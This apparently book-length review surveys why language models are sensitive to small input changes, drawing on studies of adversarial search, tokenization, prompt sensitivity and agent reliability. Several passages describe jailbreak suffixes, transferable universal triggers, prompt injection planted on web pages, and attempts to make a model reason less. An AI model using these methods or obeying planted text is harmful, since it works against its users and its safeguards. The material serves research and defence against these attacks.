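For pictures that already contain noise, a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes the assumption unnecessary. If errors make up 1 per cent of the noisy pictures at scale 0.1, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within 0.23 of an error. This holds whatever shape the error region has, because a half-space is the shape that puts the fewest noisy pictures near an error for a given error rate.

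### A rough analogue for text

The number of possible strings leads to a similar conclusion for text, although text doesn't have this geometry because nobody can change a word by 0.0006. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different strings of 20 tokens. Suppose only one in 10⁵⁰ of these strings makes it fail on some question. About 10⁴⁴ strings would then make it fail, but a tester who had tried a trillion random strings every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found one.

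This is only an argument that failures can be extremely rare and still numerous. It doesn't prove that they exist, or that anyone could find them. If the failing strings were scattered at random, with nothing to guide a search, they would be almost impossible to find. Searches succeed because a string that nearly causes a failure often helps locate one that does.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that such searches do work on text, and with additions that are more clearly neutral than the sentences about savings or the number 175. They adapted language models to simple two-way decisions, such as whether an email is spam. In one task, the model compares two passwords and has instructions to ignore anything after the second one, so a string of ten odd tokens at the end can't change the correct answer. On several of the tasks, a search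 for such strings turned more than 90 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones.

Suffixes found by search have also defeated the safety training of chatbots.

### When the worst case matters

A model can degrade gracefully on average even if some small change to an input makes it fail badly, so strings found by search don't refute the weak claim, which is about averages. They count against the strong claim only if such strings turn up in ordinary use.

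Whether inputs found by adversarial search appear in ordinary use depends on who supplies the text. A student asking for homework help has no reason to look for inputs that break the model. Spammers do have a reason, and they can send a filter thousands of versions of the same message. Someone who wants to mislead an agent can likewise plant text on a web page it will read. Because a spam filter ordinarily receives searched inputs, its accuracy on typical email is weak evidence of how well it will hold up.

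Universal triggers make this worse, because one person can find one and everyone else can copy it. Wallace and colleagues point out that the people who copy it need no skill and no access to the model's inner workings. Text found by searching on a cheap model can also work on an expensive one. For example, sentences found with DeepSeek V3 worked to some extent on R1.

Training on random strings is a poor defense against adversarial search. When Howe and colleagues trained small models this way, the success rate of a guided search fell from above 95 per cent to below 75 per cent, and larger models benefited less. Even so, worst-case and average-case failures can have the same cause. The words that made the language-inference models fail were ordinary English words, so the same shortcut presumably caused some errors on sentences that contained them naturally. In such cases, a search is a quick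 way to find a fault that also affects ordinary users.

### What makes a search more expensive?

No current model is immune to adversarial search, so researchers mostly ask how much effort a successful search takes. The record before language models was discouraging. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying that the field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". The evidence since then is better for some defenses than for others, but it comes from models now well behind the best.

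Size alone does not reliably make a model harder to fool. Howe and colleagues tested models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, the search succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size, and on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger models do take more computation to attack, if only because every attempt means running a larger model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports much the same for attacks on the safety training of three Qwen models. The larger ones took more computation to attack but were not correspondingly more robust, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

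**Adversarial training** works better. The developer attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and repeats. On several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, five rounds cut the search's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

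But the attacker can respond by searching for longer. For every model size studied, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation. The gain was smaller against larger models, so the defender might eventually have the advantage if that trend continued, although nobody has shown that it does. Training against strings at the end of the text helped larger models resist strings placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

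**More reasoning time** has given the most encouraging results, at least on tasks with clear rules. Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems containing a marked passage that the models were told to ignore. An attacker could write almost anything in that passage to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted instructions on a web page that the model had to read. The models had received no special training against these attacks.

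Extra reasoning did not help much when the rules were vague. However long the model reasoned, an automated attack could usually get some information on a forbidden subject by rephrasing the request to sound innocent. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring rather than a lack of robustness. The grading program could count an answer as a successful attack even if the model's own rules allowed it.

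They also had 40 people attack o1-preview by hand without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting, about 16 at the three middle settings, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts needed is useful, but one person can still make 23 attempts in an afternoon. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor could flag suspiciously short reasoning.

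Comparisons between different models are less favorable to reasoning. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), attacks succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time overall against reasoning models and 45.5 per cent against similar models without reasoning. But the results varied widely by kind of attack, with reasoning models doing up to 32 points worse on one and about 30 points better on another.

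## What inside a language model makes a trivial change matter?

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model receives these tokens instead of letters. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". "Young" is a single token, but with a stray "e" it becomes "youneg", which the tokenizer cuts into "you" and "neg", neither of which has anything to do with age.

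The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. It passes the vectors through a series of layers, which update them and mix in information from earlier tokens. It uses the last vector to score every token in its vocabulary, chooses the next token based on those scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A typo therefore changes the tokens, then the vectors, then the scores. If the scores change enough, the model chooses a different token, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

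A model usually recovers from a trivial change. Tsuji and colleagues tested each model only on definitions it had already answered correctly, after putting one random character into the most important token. Accuracy fell from 100 to 86 per cent for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and to 95 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter version.

They also looked for the units in the network that repair typos, by finding those that responded most strongly to misspelled words. Switching these off lowered the smallest model's accuracy on misspelled definitions by 14 points more than switching off random units did. But it lowered accuracy on correctly spelled definitions by 14 points too. The units apparently help the model process text in general, so the experiment did not isolate a mechanism for repairing typos.

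### The same text in different tokens

A typo changes both the spelling and the tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by leaving the text unchanged but splitting it into tokens in unusual places. Across 20 English-language tests with random splits, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93 per cent of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88 per cent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73 per cent. Since the text was identical, the change in tokens alone caused these losses, though the loss was small for Qwen.

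This robustness came from the models' later training in following instructions. Models without that training treated the odd tokens as spelling mistakes and continued in the same style, with replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way can also improve accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When the researchers grouped them from the right, as people do, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent.

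English is a favorable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages and found average losses of 24 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 10 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Languages whose words the tokenizer already split into many pieces lost more. So did individual English questions whose words were split this way, even after the researchers controlled for whether the model had answered them correctly with the usual tokens.

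Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, tested the tokenizer's effect more directly by training 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, starting values and sources of text but different tokenizers. They then tested the models on easy questions with realistic edits, many made by native speakers of five languages. On average, the edits reduced accuracy by 17 to 27 per cent of its original level, depending on the tokenizer.

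The mechanism was especially clear when the researchers replaced ordinary letters with decorative Unicode versions, such as letters inside circles. Thirteen of the models lost at least 51 per cent of their accuracy. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11 per cent, because its tokenizer converts decorative letters to ordinary ones before the model receives them. The other differences are harder to interpret because the tokenizers differ in several ways at once. The measured losses may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose questions that most of the models had answered correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky, as in GSM-IC.

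### When two answers are nearly tied

A change in the scores matters only if it changes which token the model chooses. Suppose a model is choosing between answers A and B, and every other token has a negligible chance. If A's score exceeds B's by d, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). In this invented example, an extra space in the prompt reduces d by 0.3 on two questions.

| | A's lead before | Probability of A | A's lead after | Probability of A | Top answer |
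|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly tied | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.2 | 45.0% | Changes to B |
| Far apart | 5.0 | 99.3% | 4.7 | 99.1% | Stays A |

If a model always chooses the top token, the edit changes its answer to the first question but not the second. If it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the edit changes its chance of answering A by 7.5 percentage points on the first question and 0.2 on the second.

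A long answer involves many such choices. If an edit had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing each token in a 200-token solution, at least one token would change 87 per cent of the time. Most of these changes would be harmless, such as "so" instead of "therefore". But the model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a different token at a critical point can lead to a different calculation.

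### The linear account

Why do the scores change as much as they do? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this with calculus. They pick a layer and treat the rest of the network as a function f. Its input is the vector h at the end of the prompt, and its output is the logarithm of the probability of a particular next token, usually the letter of the correct option. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two vectors, h₀ and h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with a straight-line approximation around h₀:

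f(h₁) ≈ f(h₀) + g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which f changes as each number in h changes. The dot means that we multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths. If the approximation is good, then

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The log probability can change by at most the maximum steepness of the function (the length of its gradient) between the two vectors, times the distance between them. If the maximum steepness is 0.05 and the distance is 20, the log probability can change by at most 1, so the probability can change by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

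Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and four sets of multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70, and the bound rose. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

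The comparison is not quite fair because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without this scaling, so some of the growth may come from a language model's vectors getting longer from layer to layer.

A high upper bound also permits a large change without causing one. If the vector moves at right angles to the gradient, the linear approximation predicts no change at all, however far it moves. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, and the predicted change would typically be about a fiftieth of the bound. (The strings in the previous section do damage because a search finds one of the rare directions that matter.)

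### Where the straight line fails

The approximation is reliable only over short distances, and two prompts with the same meaning may have vectors that are far apart. In the table's far-apart pair, A has a lead of 5, and its log probability is almost flat, with a slope of −0.0067 as the lead falls. If an edit reduces the lead by 0.3, the approximation predicts a fall of 0.0020 in the log probability, close to the true figure of 0.0023. If an edit reduces the lead by 10, it predicts a fall of 0.067, but the true fall is 5.0, so the supposed upper bound is about 75 times too low. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors, but they don't measure the part they leave out.

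Their best evidence comes from an intervention that doesn't depend on the approximation. They ran one prompt, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average gap in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49, a 12-fold difference in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three-quarters of the way through. The gap shrank in all 11 models.

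So the vector carries much of the difference between the prompts. But replacing it changes its direction as well as its distance, and the experiment can't show which matters. Replacements at later layers were also bound to work better, since copying the last vector would copy the scores themselves. The remaining gap of 0.73 is a problem for the theory, because the replacement reduces the distance at that layer to zero, which makes the bound zero too. The rest of the difference presumably reached the later layers through attention to earlier tokens, whose vectors were still those of the original prompt.

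Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used a similar method with political statements. They rewrote the statements, for example in the passive voice, and asked four models how strongly they agreed. The researchers then copied vectors from the run with the original statement into the run with the rewritten one. Copying vectors in the middle-to-late layers did most to restore the original answer. But they replaced vectors only at the last position in the prompt, so the difference may have entered the network much earlier, at the words that had changed.

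Two other results from Liu and Chu are weaker. Within each family of models, those with higher bounds switched between right and wrong answers more often, but each family had only two or three models. In nine of the 11 models, the choice of template also explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of question did. However, a template could raise or lower the scores of all the option letters together without changing which one scores highest, because some templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the list of options, after which a reply might reasonably begin with "The".

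The measured distances fit the test results. Typing errors usually moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. *Brittlebench* found that word-level noise harmed every model in its main comparison more than paraphrasing did.

### Familiar tasks and familiar answers

The linear account describes how a difference passes through a network, but not why training produced a network that treats two phrasings differently. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word would do best with tasks, answers and inputs that were common in its training text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems where frequency should not matter.

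In one test, GPT-4 decoded messages written in a cipher, common on the internet, that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51 per cent right when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Some of its errors were fluent sentences. With a rarer cipher that moves letters 12 places, for example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

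These results don't directly explain sensitivity to trivial edits, because such edits change the input but not the correct answer. The effects of input probability were much weaker and less consistent. GPT-4 encoded 21 per cent of likely sentences correctly and 11 per cent of unlikely ones. In some other tasks, however, input probability made no detectable difference, and in two counting tests the models did slightly better with the less likely input.

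McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 per cent of the time when the numbers were written in digits, 39 per cent in lower-case words, 35 per cent in capitals and 17 per cent in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". This fits the idea that familiar forms are easier, but alternating capitals probably also break words into unusual tokens, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

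In another test, the models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. They did better when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, the context in which the formula usually appears in print. But they also did better when the prompt began with an uninformative remark about returning an answer based on an input, and familiarity with the formula's usual context does not obviously explain that improvement.

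The researchers controlled the prompts, so we can be confident that the prompts caused the differences in accuracy. The link to training is less direct, because they estimated how common tasks and text were from public web text and an older model, and altered neither the training data nor the inside of the models. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found that the reasoning model o1 still decoded only 47 per cent of the ciphers with the least likely answers, compared with 92 per cent of those with the most likely. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, except on harder versions.

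### Truth and surface resemblance

A model might store a fact but fail to use it when the question looks odd, or its internal representation of the fact might itself depend on the wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) investigated the second possibility in ten open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal vector at the end of the statement. They measured success by the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, this chance was at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements.

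The researchers then added typing errors or stray punctuation to the statements, reordered their words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a poor result could not be due to an old probe failing to adapt. In general, the lower the probability the model assigned to the altered text, the worse the probes did. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, improbable statements contained word sequences that were rarer in training.

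This is still a correlation, since the researchers altered the text and only read the vectors. Typing errors make text less familiar, but they also damage the information in it, and either effect could weaken the probes. Other results suggest that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Translation did not make the text less probable, yet it harmed the probes more than the other changes did. Some familiar topics, such as American history, were fragile, while less familiar ones, such as electrical engineering, held up well. Results also varied greatly by model, with the probes' performance hardly declining for Gemma 3 4B but declining steeply for Llama 3.1 70B.

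The probes read only the vector of the last token, so when a stray comma is added at the end, they might miss information that is intact but stored elsewhere. This can't fully explain the results, because the models also became worse at telling true from false when asked directly.

### Are uncertain answers the most fragile?

These accounts are compatible, because unusual tokens are also unfamiliar from training, and any shift in the vectors can change the answer only through the final scores. But they lead to different predictions. If near-ties are the main problem, sensitivity should concentrate on questions where the model was already uncertain. If unfamiliar wording weakens the model's representation of the facts, accuracy should also fall on questions it normally answers well.

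A direct test would record the gap between the top two answers before an edit, then count how often answers change at each gap size. None of these studies did that, but several give indirect evidence. The near-tie prediction also fits the run-to-run variation described earlier, which at temperature zero occurs mostly on questions where the top two answers are nearly tied.

Larger edits can also overturn confident answers. Tsuji and colleagues selected the definitions for which each model gave the correct word the highest probability, but one typo in a key token still made Gemma 2 2B fail on 14 per cent of them. Huang and colleagues counted reversals between agreement and disagreement only if the model's answers leaned clearly one way on both versions of a statement. Gemma 3 4B still reversed in at least 3.5 per cent of these pairs for every type of rewrite. However, an average only a third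 of a point from neutral on a seven-point scale could count as a clear leaning.

Haller and colleagues repeated their test using only the exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The probes performed better at first but declined about as steeply as on the full set. This is some evidence against the idea that only shaky knowledge is fragile. However, the model may have rated a correct answer only slightly above the alternatives, and a weaker probe result doesn't mean that the model's answer changed.

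The prediction about training frequency also lacks a direct test. Researchers could train two models that differ only in how often a certain phrasing appears in their data, then compare how well each handles it. Altıntaş and colleagues ran that kind of controlled experiment on tokenizers, so the evidence that tokens cause some of the sensitivity is stronger than the evidence about familiar wording.

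## Do more general and more capable models become less sensitive?

The best case for graceful degradation comes from comparing models trained on narrow data with those trained on very broad data. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, a 2020 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compared older designs with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that had already learned from a large amount of general text. It tested both on text unlike their training examples, such as reviews of a different type of restaurant. The pretrained transformers lost much less accuracy when the text changed. More varied pretraining text helped further, but larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

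### Effective robustness

A better model usually scores higher on every test, so a high score on unusual data isn't enough to show that a model copes well with change. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a fairer measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, also from 2020. They compared many image classifiers' accuracy on a standard test with their accuracy on new kinds of pictures. For ordinary classifiers, the first figure predicted the second quite well. They defined a model's effective robustness as

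a₂ − β(a₁)

Here a₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, a₂ is its accuracy on the new pictures, and β(a₁) is the accuracy we would expect on the new pictures from an ordinary model with the same standard score. If ordinary models that score 76 on the standard test usually score 64 on the new one, a model that scores 76 and 70 on the two tests has an effective robustness of 6 points. Most techniques meant to make classifiers robust produced little or no effective robustness.

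CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, did much better. It learned from 400 million pictures and their captions and could label pictures without special training for the test. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Alec Radford and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, a classifier trained on the standard ImageNet collection.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
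|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs, collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row is unfair to ResNet-101 because it uses only photographs chosen because a very similar network had got them wrong. The other rows are still impressive.

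But these tests don't show that CLIP degrades gracefully outside its envelope. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's advantage came mainly from the variety of its training pictures. Those pictures came from the web, which has many sketches, so a sketch that lies outside ResNet-101's envelope may lie well inside CLIP's. In Woods's terms, broad training moved the boundary, and the tests don't show what happens at the new one.

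A later result suggests that the new boundary can be sharp. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A classifier that can't read would not make this mistake, but CLIP had learned to read from its training pictures.

### Noisy speech and scrambled words

Whisper, a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Radford and colleagues compared it with specialized systems on audiobook recordings with added noise from a crowded pub. Many of the specialized systems made fewer errors than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them made more errors than Whisper once the speech was less than 10 decibels louder than the noise. This is good evidence for the weak claim, because Whisper's average performance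 declined more slowly.

The strong claim that general models degrade gracefully has less support. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Unlike garbled text, these inventions give the reader no sign of an error.

GPT-4 coped well with damaged text. For *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Qi Cao and colleagues scrambled the letters inside every word of a sentence and asked models to restore the original. They measured errors by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4 reduced the distance from the original by 95 per cent, even when every letter had moved. Scrambling also breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, so such tokens can't be impossible for a capable model to handle. However, Cao and colleagues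 told GPT-4 that the text was scrambled and asked it to repair it, whereas a model that encounters damaged text during another task has to notice the damage first.

### Fifteen models at work

These examples compare broad models with narrow ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer general models are less sensitive than older ones, using 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which now have stronger successors.

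The models worked as agents on two tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code, and each has one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent helps a simulated airline customer book, change or cancel flights, and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

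GPT-4o reworded the instructions to resemble hurried messages, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One such version of a question about Paris was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The researchers then calculated

prompt robustness = min(accuracy with reworded prompts / accuracy with original prompts, 1)

A model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.9. The measure ignores improvements, so any model whose accuracy rises scores 1.

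They used the same ratio for two other disturbances. In one, the agents' tools sometimes timed out or returned errors. In the other, data came in a different format. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber", or 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 models had ratios of at least 0.95 with faulty tools, and all 15 had at least 0.91 with changed formats. With reworded prompts, the ratios ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. It seems odd that some agents cope better with faulty tools than with reworded prompts.

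### Why a paraphrase did more harm than a broken tool

The test with faulty tools was milder than it sounds, which is part of the answer. The testing program interrupted 20 per cent of tool calls but, according to the published pseudocode, then retried each interrupted call up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. All three retries fail 10.5 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent received an error on only about 2 per cent of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would see no errors about four times out of five.

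The agent also gets a warning when a tool returns an error, as MYCIN's users did when they saw "unrecognized response", but it gets no warning when it misreads an instruction.

On GAIA, the test of changed formats also altered the questions, so the contrast is not simply between tools and wording. In the published example, the test put "paris" in lower case, wrote out the date in words, and added "Please" and "Thank you". The agents handled these changes well but had more trouble when GPT-4o rewrote the whole question.

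Some of those rewrites may have changed the task. Another version of the Paris question mentions France and Paris by name, which leaves the agent less to work out. A rewrite could also lose a detail that the agent needs, and GAIA marks answers by exact match, with some allowance for formatting. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the information, but the only filtering they describe removed stray formatting and very short outputs. The GAIA ratios may therefore exaggerate how sensitive the models are to rewording that leaves the task unchanged.

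Rewording did less damage in τ-bench than in GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misunderstanding often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, an agent that understands a question slightly differently may run a different search, read different pages and diverge further with each step. If this is right, a model that seems robust in a tightly controlled job could be much less robust in an open-ended one.

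### How much can 26 tasks show?

Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a prompt ratio of 0.872, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a perfect 1.000 for the successor model. This apparent progress depends on very few results.

The paper describes five runs of each task, but the figures on both pages fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 78 per set of prompts. If there were three, GPT-5.2 succeeded 47 times with the original prompts and 41 times with the reworded ones. Its consistency score also implies that six tasks had mixed results even when the prompt stayed the same. With that much variation between runs, the difference between two sets of 78 runs has a standard deviation of about 3.5 successes, so a gap of six could easily be due to chance.

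Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* illustrates another weakness of the ratio. Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest and weakest models, also scored a perfect 1.000, but it completed only 20.5 per cent of the tasks, so its success rate had little room to fall. Like other averages, the ratio can also hide opposite changes on individual tasks. The reasoning applied to GPT-5.2 implies that seven of Haiku's 26 tasks had mixed results even without rewording.

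### What changed between generations

GAIA is better evidence because it has more than six times as many tasks. Run-to-run variation would typically change a model's average there by only one to three points. The table combines the GAIA ratios with model names and accuracies from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and *Agent* page for GPT-5.5. The last three columns are calculated from the other two.

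| Model | Accuracy, original prompts | Ratio | Accuracy, reworded prompts | Points lost | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 32% | 14 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 70% | 10 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 43% | 9 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 66% | 11 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 57% | 6 | 15% |

Whether the Gemini models became less sensitive depends on the measure. The newer Pro model had a slightly higher ratio than the older one, 0.86 against 0.82, but lost about as many points. Rewording increased its errors by 45 per cent, against 20 per cent for the older model, because it makes far fewer errors on the original prompts. The newer Flash model improved on both the ratio and points lost, though its errors also rose by a larger proportion than the older version's.

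Users are still much better off with the newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly with reworded prompts than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the original ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's number of correct answers fell by about a seventh when the questions were phrased more casually.

Claude seems to have improved most. Going by the paper's descriptions of the two models' confidence, the ratio was probably 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.7. If so, the ratio averages 0.90 for the four newest models and 0.79 for the other 11.

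Capability alone is a weaker predictor of sensitivity. The average ratio is 0.84 for the eight models that score above 45 per cent accuracy and 0.80 for the seven that score below 35 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most accurate models on the original prompts but among the more sensitive to rewording. In *Brittlebench*, too, the strongest models generally lost less to disturbances than the weakest, but not consistently.

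Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The overall reliability score gives equal weight to robustness, consistency between runs, and how well the model's confidence predicts success, so a flat score doesn't show that sensitivity to wording stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently became much less sensitive to rewording while its overall score slipped from 0.85 to 0.84, mainly because its confidence became less informative.

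Sensitivity must disappear on tasks that a model has completely mastered, because the model answers every version of every question correctly. An optimist could argue that enough capability must therefore eventually remove the problem. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder ones. People will also give a better model harder tasks, where it succeeds only some of the time and the wording may matter again.

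### Confidence improved unevenly

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They scored these ratings on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so a perfectly calibrated agent succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks where it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect score on either measure is 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on discrimination.

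A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and its confidence is always 80 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which tasks it failed.

GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on both measures in τ-bench. Its calibration was 0.89, up from 0.73, and its discrimination was 0.72, up from 0.57. The GAIA results were less encouraging:

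| Model | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (probable) | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (probable) | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash made fewer than half as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was only slightly better than chance at telling its failures from its successes. Perhaps the newer model had learned to avoid the errors that were easiest to detect, leaving mostly ones it couldn't. Unusually, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently less confident than its results justified. That is safer than overconfidence, but the model was also worse at telling its failures from its successes, so its confidence was less useful for deciding which answers to check.

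### Fixing the prompt

Developers don't have to wait for sensitivity to fade, and it may not fade on its own. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh that compares several remedies, reports that in one older family of models, Llama 2, the variation between prompts grew slightly as the models became larger. The standard deviation was 0.133 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.156 for the one with 70 billion.

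Some remedies reduce sensitivity without changing the model. A developer can measure the model's bias towards certain answers by giving it an empty question, such as "N/A", and then correct for that bias. Developers can also search for a prompt that works well, or ask each question in several ways and combine the answers, which means running the model several times per question. These remedies only work while they are in use, and developers have to repeat the work whenever the task changes.

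Searching for the best prompt is also limited because different questions may need different wordings. Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly only with wording A, and question 2 correctly only with wording B. Each wording scores 50 per cent, so neither is better, yet whether the model answers each question correctly depends entirely on the wording.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measures this by comparing two gaps. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst wording for each question, averaged over all the questions. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst wording when each wording gets a single average score. The interaction fraction is

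1 − global gap / local gap

In the example, the local gap is 1 and the global gap is 0, so the fraction is 100 per cent. In the thesis's experiments, the fraction averaged 54 per cent and exceeded 70 per cent on some tests. Even the best single prompt would therefore leave much of the sensitivity in place, because the best wording varies from question to question.

### Training against sensitivity

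A more permanent solution is to train the model on many wordings of each instruction. The thesis tests several ways of doing this on four models, including Qwen3 8B, from two families.

The simplest method adds the extra wordings to the training data. Consistency regularization also penalizes the model when its output probabilities differ between wordings of the same question. Contrastive training moves the model's internal vectors for those wordings closer together and the vectors for different questions further apart.

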